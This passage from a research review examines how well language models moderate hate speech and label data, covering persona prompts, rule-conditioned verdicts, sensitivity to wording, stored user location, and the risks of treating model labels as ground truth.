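Their later results undermine this suggestion. When they compared Nemo's persona verdicts with human labels, every kappa was slightly below zero, so the verdicts matched people's no better than chance. Two personas can agree with each other as often as two real groups do even if both are wrong about most comments. Without a persona, Nemo had agreed with human majorities at 0.53 to 0.71 on a smaller set of comments. The large drop suggests that the persona prompt disrupted the model's answers or that something went wrong in the analysis.

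Piot and Parapar also tested whether people judge differently when a comment attacks their own group. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, by Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, had also highlighted how annotators' characteristics interact with the target's. Piot and Parapar measured how much each group's agreement with everyone else changed when that group was the target. Among Black annotators, kappa rose from 0.47 on other comments to 0.67 on comments about Black people. It rose by a similar amount among gay annotators but fell by about 0.15 among both men and women. Llama's Black and gay personas shifted in the same direction as real annotators, while the other two models mostly changed little or shifted in the wrong direction.

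The paper treats a rise in agreement as greater sensitivity to attacks on one's own group, but it could equally mean less sensitivity. If women flag more attacks on women than other people do, their agreement with other people falls. Comparing how often each group flags the comments, as the study of political personas did for attacks on each side, would measure sensitivity more directly. Some of the samples are also very small, with only 16 comments targeting straight people and 38 targeting atheists.

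In the third test, each persona had to predict another group's verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B, a male persona's own verdicts had a kappa of 0.17 with women's majority vote. The kappa rose to 0.44 when the persona was prompted to predict what women would think. A White persona's agreement with Black annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

Most of this gain wasn't specific to the demographic group. The same change of prompt raised the White persona's agreement with the majority of all annotators by 0.285, almost as much as the 0.298 gain with Black annotators. The indirect question seems mainly to have undone damage from the persona. The gain disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which the researchers tested only for gender. Its male and female personas agreed with each other at 0.90, far more than real men and women did.

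### When a model's estimate beats a person's label

Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for using models. They ask a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to pretend to be a woman, and compare its answer with the percentage who did. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), whom they cite, also found that models describe a distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate it.

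One person's label is a poor estimate of a group's average, even when that person belongs to the group. Suppose 60 percent of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 0 or 100 percent, so it is off by at least 40 points. A model that estimates 75 percent is off by only 15 points.

The general formula for the average of k estimates is

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V ÷ k,

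where V is the variance of a single estimate and γ the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Random members of the group have no bias and uncorrelated errors, so their error is V ÷ k and shrinks towards 0 as more people answer. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so V is small but its bias remains however often the researcher asks. A model therefore has the advantage when there are few human labels and loses it when there are many.

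In the experiment, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Many hate speech datasets have no more labels per post than that, and few of those labels come from any one group. But this is a modest standard, because an average of so few labels is imprecise. For the comment that 60 percent of women find toxic, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average is typically off by about 28 percentage points with three labels and 22 with five.

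The models also estimated a group's reactions more accurately than people did. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would find a comment toxic, and women were notably worse at predicting men's reactions than men were. The models' errors varied less between groups. If an organisation can't recruit members of a group, a model may therefore be a better substitute than annotators from outside that group.

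This advantage shrinks for smaller groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, all 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Accuracy was also generally lower for less common racial groups. But several models estimated the views of young men with little education more accurately than those of young people in general.

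Reasoning before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH" and estimated that 42 percent of them would find the comment toxic, but 89 percent did. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model applies its own rule for what counts as toxic instead of estimating how people would react.

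They also tested whether the models could predict differences between groups. For each comment, they compared the real difference between two groups' averages with the difference the model predicted. For women and men, the best of 19 models had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people predicting their own group's views. The difference between these correlations was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation across comments in the real difference between women and men.

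When predicting differences between men and non-binary people, human estimators scored 0.31, significantly outperforming three models that scored below 0.08. This advantage is tentative because the researchers compared many models, the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03, and the non-binary averages come from about 15 people per comment. The real differences between women and non-binary people were too small for people or models to predict.

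### Why the studies seem to disagree

The same predictions can look good or bad depending on what a researcher compares them with. Suppose 50 percent of men and 60 percent of women would flag a post, and a model estimates 57 percent for men and 53 percent for women. Each estimate is off by 7 points, about as accurate as the average of 50 people's labels. But the model wrongly estimates that men are more likely than women to flag the post. Even someone who knew both true rates could correctly predict an individual woman's verdict only 60 percent of the time.

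Amin and colleagues' favourable result comes from the first comparison, with the group's average. They also made the second, testing for differences between groups, and the results were much weaker. Studies that score a model against individual annotators make the third comparison, which limits how well any demographic prompt can do. Occhipinti and colleagues set another target, requiring a model to match both the average of a group's votes and how they spread over the scale.

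The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion even when the target stays the same. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, added annotators' attributes to the prompts of three models without training them on the task. On POPQUORN, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 45 to 75 percent, but its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks the comments, fell from 0.547 to 0.466, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its average recall over the two classes was 50 percent, the same as for a model that gives every comment the same answer. The prompt had mostly changed the model's threshold to one that happened to suit a dataset of largely inoffensive comments.

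Across the three models and two datasets, demographic prompts lowered AUROC in five of six cases. Demographic attributes did help two small language models that Cai and Zafarani trained on annotators' labels, raising AUROC in all four cases, by 0.005 and 0.006 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and by 0.024 and 0.075 on POPQUORN. The comparison isn't exact because the prompting test used different models. Still, a trained model can learn from the labels how a group's judgments differ, while a prompted one has to rely on associations it already has.

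Cai and Zafarani also examined when training with demographics helps, using 1,400 random splits of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets. The gain was larger when annotators mostly agreed in the training data and disagreed in the test data. A group's tendencies are easier to learn from consistent labels, and they can explain more of the variation in labels when annotators disagree. More training data also helped, as did having the same combinations of attributes in both sets.

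In one favourable case, a trained model's AUROC was 0.647 from the text alone, 0.645 with demographic attributes shuffled among annotators and 0.660 with the real attributes. Zhang and Çöltekin's otherwise encouraging study of detailed profiles, described earlier, lacked this shuffled control. The test annotators were new to the model, so it couldn't have gained by recognising individuals. Real demographic information therefore does seem to help trained models, but even here the gain over text alone was only 0.013.

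Cai and Zafarani's own model uses demographics only where the text leaves room for doubt. It first scores the text alone, then adds

adjustment × α,

where the adjustment depends on the text and the annotator's attributes, and α rises from near 0 to near 1 as the text-only prediction becomes less certain. With one language model for tweets, this raised the gain from demographics from 0.0015 to 0.0032 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and from 0.024 to 0.042 on POPQUORN. Applied to moderation, the design would leave a clear threat alone and consult the annotator's background only on borderline posts.

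### A person's past labels say more

Demographics predict individuals' judgments poorly, partly because members of a group differ so much. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* argues that even dividing people into members and non-members of a target group assumes that all members experience hate in the same way. Two women of the same age and education can have quite different thresholds for what they consider hateful, and a demographic prompt gives the model no way to tell them apart.

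Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, *Beyond Demographics* by Orlikowski and colleagues and *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* by Sorensen and colleagues, as evidence that a person's past annotations or stated values predict their judgments better than their demographics do. A few dozen labels can show that someone tolerates swearing but flags insults about religion, which a list of demographic attributes would not reveal.

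The drawback is that researchers have to collect those labels, which simulating annotators was meant to avoid. A small sample may be enough to fix part of the problem, the error in a group's average rating. If a model's estimates for Black annotators are on average 10 points too high on 50 comments that Black annotators have rated, a researcher can subtract 10 points from its other estimates. This would correct the general overrating of offensiveness that caused most of the error in Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment. It wouldn't help the model recognise which comments Black annotators judge differently from everyone else.

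## How much do the wording of the rule and the context change the verdict?

Besides demographic details, a verdict can depend on the operator's choice of rule, its wording and layout, and what the operator tells the model about a post besides its text. If a platform stops banning insults, a post that is merely insulting should stay up, but turning the policy's paragraphs into bullet points should make no difference. Language models often give a post the same verdict under rules that require different ones, and they sometimes change a verdict when only the layout has changed.

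### One post under two rules

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models switch verdicts when the rule changes. They wrote three rules:

- The appearance rule bans posts in which sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allows mild or passing uses.
- The intention rule bans posts whose author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
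- The instructions rule bans posts that give practical guidance for harmful behaviour, or details specific enough to imitate.

Each model judged every post under each rule without seeing the other rules. The researchers then took the rules in pairs and counted how often the model was right under both. They did this separately for posts that should get the same label under both rules and for posts that should get different labels. They call the second figure different-label pair accuracy.

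An invented example shows why accuracy under each rule isn't enough. Suppose one rule bans encouraging people to cheat in exams and another bans explaining how to do it. "Everyone should cheat on Friday" breaks only the first rule. "Teachers, check the water bottles, because students write answers inside the label" breaks only the second. A test has five posts of each kind and 90 that break neither rule. A model that flags only these ten posts, but flags them under both rules, is 95 percent accurate under each rule and misses no violations. But it judges each of the ten posts wrongly under one of the rules, so its different-label pair accuracy is 0.

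The models did worst at separating the intention rule from the instructions rule. The table shows their different-label pair accuracy for these two rules on four datasets.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | Toxic-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

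Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25 percent of these pairs right, and seven of the 16 results are no better. Llama, for example, flagged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both rules, although the question contains no instructions.

On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 was 91 percent accurate under the intention rule and 98 percent accurate under the instructions rule. Its pair accuracy could still be as low as 29 percent because the two rules require different labels for only about one comment in eight, a share implied by the published results. Nearly all the other comments break neither rule, and GPT-5.2 got 99 percent of the same-label pairs right.

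Under the appearance rule, the models flagged mild language that the rule allows, so they often made mistakes on posts that should have passed under both rules. GPT-5.2 was right on 74 percent of the Civil Comments pairs where the appearance and intention rules required different labels, but on only 46 percent of those where they required the same label.

The labels are approximate. GPT-4.1 scored each post from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how much sensitive language it contained and how far it was organised as instructions, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. One formula lets vivid description of a harmful subject count as a breach of the instructions rule, so a graphic account of an assault could qualify. Five people checked 200 posts, and their majority verdicts matched the labels 82 percent of the time for appearance, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for instructions.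 If those rates hold generally, a perfect model would be scored correct on about 82 percent of the intention–instructions pairs, far above any result in the table.

The Toxic-Chat results are the weakest evidence because the dataset's labels may be faulty. All four models were 63 or 64 percent accurate on it under the instructions rule, despite their very different sizes. The models are also all at least a year old, and newer ones may be better at switching between rules.

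Adding a definition to a prompt can also change a model's reasons without changing its verdict. *Policy Over Purpose* audited eight systems on 300 posts with reclaimed slurs, with and without the definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use mentioned earlier. The definitions changed the models' reasons more than their verdicts. An operator who checked a revised policy by reading the model's reasons could therefore wrongly conclude that the revision had worked. The systems that had a built-in policy instead of one written in the prompt did not respond to the definitions.

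### Several violations and changing rules

Real posts can break several rules at once, and platforms differ in what they allow. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on both problems. In the first task, models had to name every violation in 1,400 posts, choosing from 12 categories. Of these, 980 posts contained a violation, and 81 percent of those contained more than one.

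Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of 0.54. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so the 575 posts with insults count far more than the 34 that involve drug abuse, while macro-F1 weights the categories equally. Dong and colleagues conclude that models catch common violations and miss rarer ones in the same post. Missing rare violations is one possible cause of a low macro-F1, but naming rare violations that aren't in the gold label also lowers it. For an antisemitic joke about gas chambers, the gold label has only religion and gender, but Gemini named five categories, and many readers would agree with some of the extra ones.

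The gold labels come mostly from a committee of three models: DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. People decided only the cases where all three disagreed. The same three models were tested on these labels, so their scores may be too high. Another model, Grok-3, wrote some of the posts by merging two shorter texts, so those posts may combine violations in ways that ordinary users don't.

Finding one violation is enough to flag a post if a platform bans every category, but identifying every category in the post matters when the platform allows some of them, as in the second task. Models judged 2,000 posts under four sets of rules, each allowing anything it didn't explicitly forbid. The esports rules, for example, allow general insults but forbid insults about gender. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models.

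| Setting | Some of what the rules forbid | DeepSeek-v3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults, immoral behaviour | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| News livestream | Hate over nationality or religion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Esports chat | Hate over religion, insults about gender | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Coding forum | All hate, prejudice about gender | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

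Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores to safety training that overrides the permissions. They cite GPT-4.1's precision, which was 72 percent under the shopping rules and 51 percent under the esports rules. Some verdicts fit this explanation. For example, GPT-4o mini flagged an insult under rules that allowed insults, and its stated reason was that the rules didn't permit it.

The scores alone don't establish the explanation, because precision and F1 depend on how many posts break the rules. In the 2,000 posts, roughly 1,150 labels are for behaviours that the shopping rules forbid and 400 to 500 are for behaviours that the esports rules forbid. If the share of violating posts fell from 50 to 29 percent, GPT-4.1's precision would fall from 72 to 51 percent even with the same error rates. A more direct test would measure how often each model flags insults under rules that allow them and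 under rules that don't.

Showing the models two worked examples raised average F1 on the changing rules by 0.03 across six models, with the largest gain, 0.07, on the coding forum. Letting a model reason before answering raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55, and it made both models worse at naming every violation.

The rules also affected whether a model gave a usable answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b failed to give one for 38 to 46 percent of the posts under three of the rule sets, but for only 13 percent of the same posts under the coding forum's rules. Dong and colleagues left this model out of the comparison. A platform would have to decide how to handle posts for which its model gives no usable answer.

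### Equivalent wordings of one policy

When the policy text is part of the prompt, every detail of its wording can affect the output. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify measured this by having GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 labelled requests that users had typed to create playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating.

Researchers rewrote the same policy in several styles while trying to keep its meaning. The model was most accurate with the version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with the wordiest version. Changing the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also changed accuracy. In another test, accuracy generally rose as the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, so length wasn't harmful in itself. The added material clarified where the boundaries lay, while the wordy version mostly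 repeated what the original already covered.

Two of the rewritten policies had almost the same accuracy, 78.90 percent for one that differed from the original in punctuation and 78.97 percent for one that was more concise. Yet they led to different verdicts on some requests, and their accuracy differed by category. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models or prompts produce different verdicts on individual cases.

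Palla and colleagues don't report how many requests got different verdicts under the two versions. Each version was wrong on about 21 percent of requests, so the share blocked under one and allowed under the other could be anywhere from zero, if both made the same errors, to about 42 percent, if they never erred on the same request.

Some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. When Hu reworded the moderation instruction without changing its meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous fell from 97 to 49 percent. On the same benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's rate went from 34 to 35 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 21 to 24. But a model that tolerates rewording can still react to another irrelevant change. On moral judgements, swapping the letters of the two answer options turned Gemma from a model that flagged too much into one that missed 46 percent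 of harmful items, up from 6 percent. (The order of a series of questions can have a similar effect, as the Rasch study of thresholds found.)

### Place names and invented votes

Platforms often know where someone wrote a post and how many users reported it. *Hate Personified* tested how adding such information to the prompt affects the verdict. It used GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, both long obsolete, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

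One experiment used 1,580 English posts labelled by annotators from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore. FlanT5-XXL judged all of them and GPT-3.5 judged a random sample of 500. The researchers added a sentence such as "The following statement was made in Singapore" and compared the verdicts with those of annotators from that country. FlanT5-XXL's agreement with the annotators rose for all five countries. GPT-3.5 still matched the American, British and Australian annotators better than the South African and Singaporean ones. A test that named the wrong country would have shown whether FlanT5-XXL was using knowledge of each place or responding to the presence of an extra sentence.

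Where someone wrote a post can be relevant, because a word may be a slur in one country and harmless in another. Another person's opinion of the post is not relevant, at least when researchers made it up, as they did in some of the persona prompts described earlier. Yet GPT-3.5 flagged 70 percent of posts when the prompt described a male annotator who had judged the post hateful, and 44 percent when he had judged it not hateful. FlanT5-XXL flagged at most 3 percent of posts when the annotator had supposedly found no hate, whichever annotator the prompt described.

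The researchers then prefaced HateXplain posts with a made-up statement that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of annotators had labelled the post hateful. The further apart two stated percentages were, the less the model's verdicts under them agreed. This is an anchoring effect, in which a number given beforehand shifts a judgement towards it.

The models weren't necessarily unreasonable to use the votes, since they couldn't detect that the numbers were false, and genuine votes would be good evidence. But people can manufacture votes. If a platform put report counts in the prompt, a group of users could get a harmless post removed by reporting it together. The paper advises against adding such numbers without checking their quality. An operator could also leave reports out of the prompt and use them only to decide which posts the moderator checks first.

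### A stored country and language

Chatbots now store details about their users and add them to later prompts. Where a post came from may help explain its meaning, but under a single global rule, the location of the person asking about it shouldn't change the verdict. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) compared five open-weight models' verdicts on 4,826 posts when the prompt named the user's country and when it named none. Twelve of the countries had weak legal protection of human rights, women's rights or LGBTQ+ rights. In separate runs, they translated the posts into the country's official language.

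| Model | Miss rate, no country | With a country | Translated, no country | Translated, with a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 71% | 32% | 71% |
| Mistral Nemo | 17% | 31% | 17% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 75% | 56% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 42% | 32% | 41% | 41% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% |

Translation alone changed the miss rates by about 2 percentage points at most, while naming a country in the prompt more than doubled Llama's miss rate. DeepSeek missed fewer hateful posts when a country was named, but its macro F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.55, so its false alarms must have risen sharply.

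The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of stored memory. The prompt instructs the model to adopt the identity of someone from the country and answer strictly in accordance with it. A memory feature would be more likely to record that the user lives in Qatar, without instructing the model to think like a Qatari.

Much of the change may also come from the instruction to adopt a persona, whichever country it names. On the same posts, Llama's miss rate was 62 percent with a Ugandan identity and 79 percent with a Bruneian one, a difference of 17 points. But even the Ugandan identity raised the rate by 30 points over the prompt without a country. A control prompt that assigned an identity without naming a country would show how much of those 30 points is due to geography.

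Piot and colleagues tried to repair the models with further training. For each training post, the model produced one verdict with a country in the prompt and one without. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

loss = average loss × (1 + α),

where the average covers both verdicts. The penalty α was above zero only if the model was right without the country but wrong with it, or if it gave an invalid answer. Otherwise α was 0. The training used just four countries: Afghanistan, Brunei, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

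Llama's macro F1 with a country in the prompt rose considerably, from 0.63 to 0.72, and to 0.73 when the training also included translated posts. Its miss rate when given a Ugandan or Nigerian identity fell from about 62 to 25 percent, although the training included neither country. The gap between its scores with and without a country in the prompt shrank from 0.12 to 0.05.

That gap is the better measure of the repair, since training on labelled hate speech should improve a model's scores anyway. By this measure, the repair worked only for Llama. Nemo's gap rose from 0.055 to 0.063, and Phi's stayed at about 0.07. The results compare the repaired models only with the originals, so they don't show whether the same training without the penalty would have helped Llama as much.

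Doubtful labels also make the remaining errors harder to interpret. Piot and colleagues examined 100 posts that were labelled hateful but that the repaired models had classified as not hateful. They doubted the label on 74 of them, including "I hate racist people very much."

### Roles and points of view

An operator's prompt often gives the model a role. Researchers seem not to have compared how models moderate when they answer as a layperson, an expert moderator and a typical reader. In the nearest test, Kotte (2026, *Two Wrongs, No Right*) had three models with 7 billion parameters label 500 tweets under four prompts. One prompt gave only the task, one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a deterministic labelling function, and one allowed brief reasoning. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each model labelled as hate speech. According to the gold labels,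 43 percent of the tweets are hate speech.

| Model | Task only | Safety and fairness | Labelling function | Brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 43% | 40% | 37% | 47% |
| Mistral | 75% | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 69% | 68% | 68% |

Prompts that stressed safety made all three models flag slightly less content. Changing the prompt moved a model's figure by at most about 10 percentage points, compared with up to 32 for changing the model. No prompt brought Mistral or Qwen close to the gold labels.

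With the plain prompt, Zephyr flagged exactly the right share of tweets, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 24 percent of the others. Similarly, many verdicts can change even when the share flagged barely does. If Qwen had switched 50 tweets from hate speech to benign and 50 others from benign to hate speech, its row in the table would look the same.

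There is a little more evidence on whether it matters whose opinion the prompt asks for. As the previous section described, Llama 3.1 8B came closer to women's verdicts when asked what women would think than when asked for a male persona's own view, but a larger version showed no such gain. Many moderation prompts leave the point of view unclear. For example, one prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) defines a toxic comment as one likely to make "you" leave a discussion. It isn't obvious whether a model should answer for itself or for an average reader, since a model can't leave a discussion in the ordinary sense. In the same study, models also answer separate questions about abuse, hate speech and personal attacks, and judge replies with and without the comment before them, so a researcher can vary the question while keeping the text the same.

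### Measuring the effect of wording

An evaluator can measure wording effects by writing several equivalent prompts, running each on the same posts, and comparing the verdicts. The prompts should differ only in features that are not supposed to affect the verdict, such as phrasing, layout and the order of the answer options. "Is this post hateful?" and "Does this post break the rule below?" are not equivalent, since people answer such questions differently too. Someone who knows the policy should confirm before the test that the versions mean the same thing.

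The results should include the range of the false-alarm and miss rates across the prompts, and the flip share, here the share of posts that don't get the same verdict from every prompt. Adding prompts tends to raise it, as adding groups does in a swap test, so the average disagreement between two prompts is better for comparing studies. If k of m prompts flag a post, the share of prompt pairs that disagree about it is

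2k(m − k) ÷ (m(m − 1)).

Suppose an evaluator runs five prompts on 1,000 posts. The prompts all agree on 940 posts, split four to one on 40 and split three to two on 20, so the flip share is 6 percent. The formula gives 0.4 for each four-to-one split and 0.6 for each three-to-two split. On average, two prompts therefore disagree on (40 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 1,000, or 2.8 percent, of posts.

Whether 6 percent is a lot depends on how many posts the moderator flags. If each prompt flags about 50 of the 1,000 posts, the 60 posts with unstable verdicts outnumber the posts that any single prompt flags. The evaluator should also run one prompt five times, because some models give different answers to identical prompts. Only disagreement above the level found in these repeated runs comes from the wording.

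A low flip share alone isn't enough, because a model that flags nothing never changes its verdict. The evaluator also needs posts that require different labels under different rules, like the two about exam cheating, and should report how often the model gets both verdicts right.

Posts whose verdict changes with the wording of the prompt are good candidates for human review, although running five prompts on every post costs about five times as much as running one. An operator could run the extra prompts only where the model's confidence is low, but would miss any confident verdicts that depend on the wording. Palla and colleagues also recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it. If removals suddenly rise, reviewers can rerun the old and new prompts on the same posts to see whether the edit caused the rise.

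## Can model labels replace human labels as ground truth?

Most of the experiments described so far test models against human labels. Many researchers and platforms now use a language model's labels as the standard instead, because they can't pay people to label millions of posts. How much a wrong label matters depends on what they use it for.

### Training, scoring and measuring

A large language model is often too slow and expensive to run on every post, so a platform might have it label 100,000 posts and train a small classifier on those labels. Consistent errors in the labels do more harm than random ones. If the model gets a random tenth of the labels wrong, most posts of any given kind still have the right label, and the classifier can learn the pattern. But if the model flags every post with a reclaimed slur, the classifier will probably learn to do the same.

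Model labels can also serve as the answer key for scoring another model. Suppose there are two possible labels, the key is right on 90 percent of posts and a moderator is right on 80 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the moderator matches the key on only 74 percent of posts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so its score is too low. If it makes all the errors in the key plus some of its own, it matches on 90 percent, which is too high. Unrelated errors lower the scores of all reasonably good moderators without changing their order, but shared errors can change the order by favouring whichever moderator most resembles the model that produced the key.

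When researchers measure something, such as the share of posts that are hateful, the balance of errors matters more than their number. The moderator in the 1,000-post example was 98.6 percent accurate, but it flagged 20 posts when only 10 were harmful, so it would have doubled the measured rate of harm. In general,

measured share = false-alarm rate + true share × (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

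Suppose 10 percent of posts in one community and 14 percent in another are hateful. If a model wrongly flags 5 percent of the non-hateful posts and misses 20 percent of the hateful ones, it will label 12.5 and 15.5 percent of posts as hateful. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, which makes it easier to overlook. If the model wrongly flags more posts in one community, perhaps because it mislabels the dialect its members write in, the labels can also show a gap that doesn't exist.

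### The case for model labels

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that models label large datasets quickly and cheaply, don't tire, and avoid human misreadings of the guidelines. The last advantage is doubtful for moderation, since models often gave a post the same verdict under rules that required different ones. Model labels also spare people from viewing the threats and violent images that a human team would have to label.

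Models do best where a written rule settles the answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that models are already close to human accuracy on objective tasks but less consistent on subjective ones. Detailed guidelines can make moderation more like an objective task, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. When Hu had two recent models relabel benchmark items, the new labels also mostly matched the existing ones.

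A model's labels can be closer to an expert's than those of less experienced people are. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify evaluative language in TED talks using a complicated theory. The students didn't agree well with one another. The models agreed best with a senior researcher who had worked with the theory before.

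A model's consistency is weak evidence that its labels can replace human ones, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes reliability, getting the same result each time, from validity, measuring the right thing. A model that flags every post containing the word "gay" is perfectly reliable but not valid, because many of those posts are harmless. The usual evidence for validity is that a model's ratings correlate with people's, but this counts for little if the people were given vague instructions. People and models are also sometimes given different tasks. On one benchmark of text summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5, while a later study had a model rate it from 1 to 3.

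Hate speech is a hard case because judging it is often subjective. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that models can't fully replace human judgement, especially on subjective tasks.

### What a classifier learns from a model's labels

When a language model makes a consistent error in its labels, classifiers trained on those labels can learn it, as a study of dialect shows. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on labels from language models, then tested them on tweets in African American English and standard American English. The classifiers assigned the African American English tweets to categories such as hate, abuse or racism more often than the standard American English tweets, and produced more false positives on them.

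The false alarms are stronger evidence than the higher flag rate, which could simply mean that the two sets of tweets differed. But the false-alarm rate depends on the gold labels. If the annotators were too ready to flag the dialect, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

Human labels can pass on the same bias, as the older Twitter datasets did, so going back to whatever human labels are available wouldn't solve the problem. One correction also reduced the bias in annotators but increased it in models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2019 study by Sap and others in which telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to label it offensive. When Okpala and Cheng put the dialect in the prompt, the models flagged more of the African American English tweets. The dialect may remind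 people that a word can have another meaning, while models may have learned from their training text to associate the dialect with offensive labels. Whatever the cause, a correction that works on annotators needs to be tested separately on models.

### When annotators see the model's answer

A common compromise is to have a model suggest labels and people review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels in an experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators identified themes in conversations rather than moderating content. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, with 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or an employer's influence on the decision to get vaccinated.

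Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as a list, a list marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B.

| | Scored against independent labels | Scored against labels made with the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
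| GPT-4, average F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, average F1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The two columns use the same model suggestions but different human labels. The majority chose about 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 suggested when annotators worked without help, and 81 to 87 percent when they could see the suggestions, depending on how these appeared on the screen. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI didn't prevent the increase.

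Evaluating a model against labels that people produced by reviewing its output is circular, because the model influences the labels used to grade it. Suppose a model matches people's independent labels on 70 percent of posts. If reviewers accept 60 percent of the model labels they would otherwise have disagreed with, the model will match 88 percent of their labels without having improved. If they accept every label, it will score 100 percent regardless of its accuracy.

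The suggestions may also have made the labels better. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and agreement among the annotators had been only poor to moderate without help, so a suggestion could have reminded them of a theme they had overlooked. Labels from experts who hadn't seen the suggestions would help show how much of the change was improvement. But even if the assisted labels were better, scoring models against them would still favour the model that made the suggestions over its competitors.

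The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. In the independent labels, basing decisions on data was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, with 4 excerpts, but it had 19 in the labels made with GPT-4's list. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

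Replacing human labels with model labels doesn't remove the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as ground truth, Llama's F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against human labels. The two models interpreted the themes in similar ways that the annotators did not share. The GMP benchmark described earlier has a similar weakness, because three of the models it tested had also produced most of its gold labels.

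A moderation decision involves fewer options than a choice among 20 themes, so the effect may be smaller. But it could still occur on a platform where reviewers see a model's decision before making their own. If the platform then calculates the model's precision from the reviewers' decisions, the figure will probably be too high. Reviewers should therefore label test posts before they see the model's decisions.

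### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested model labels as a measuring tool on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including three on hate speech. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

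| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

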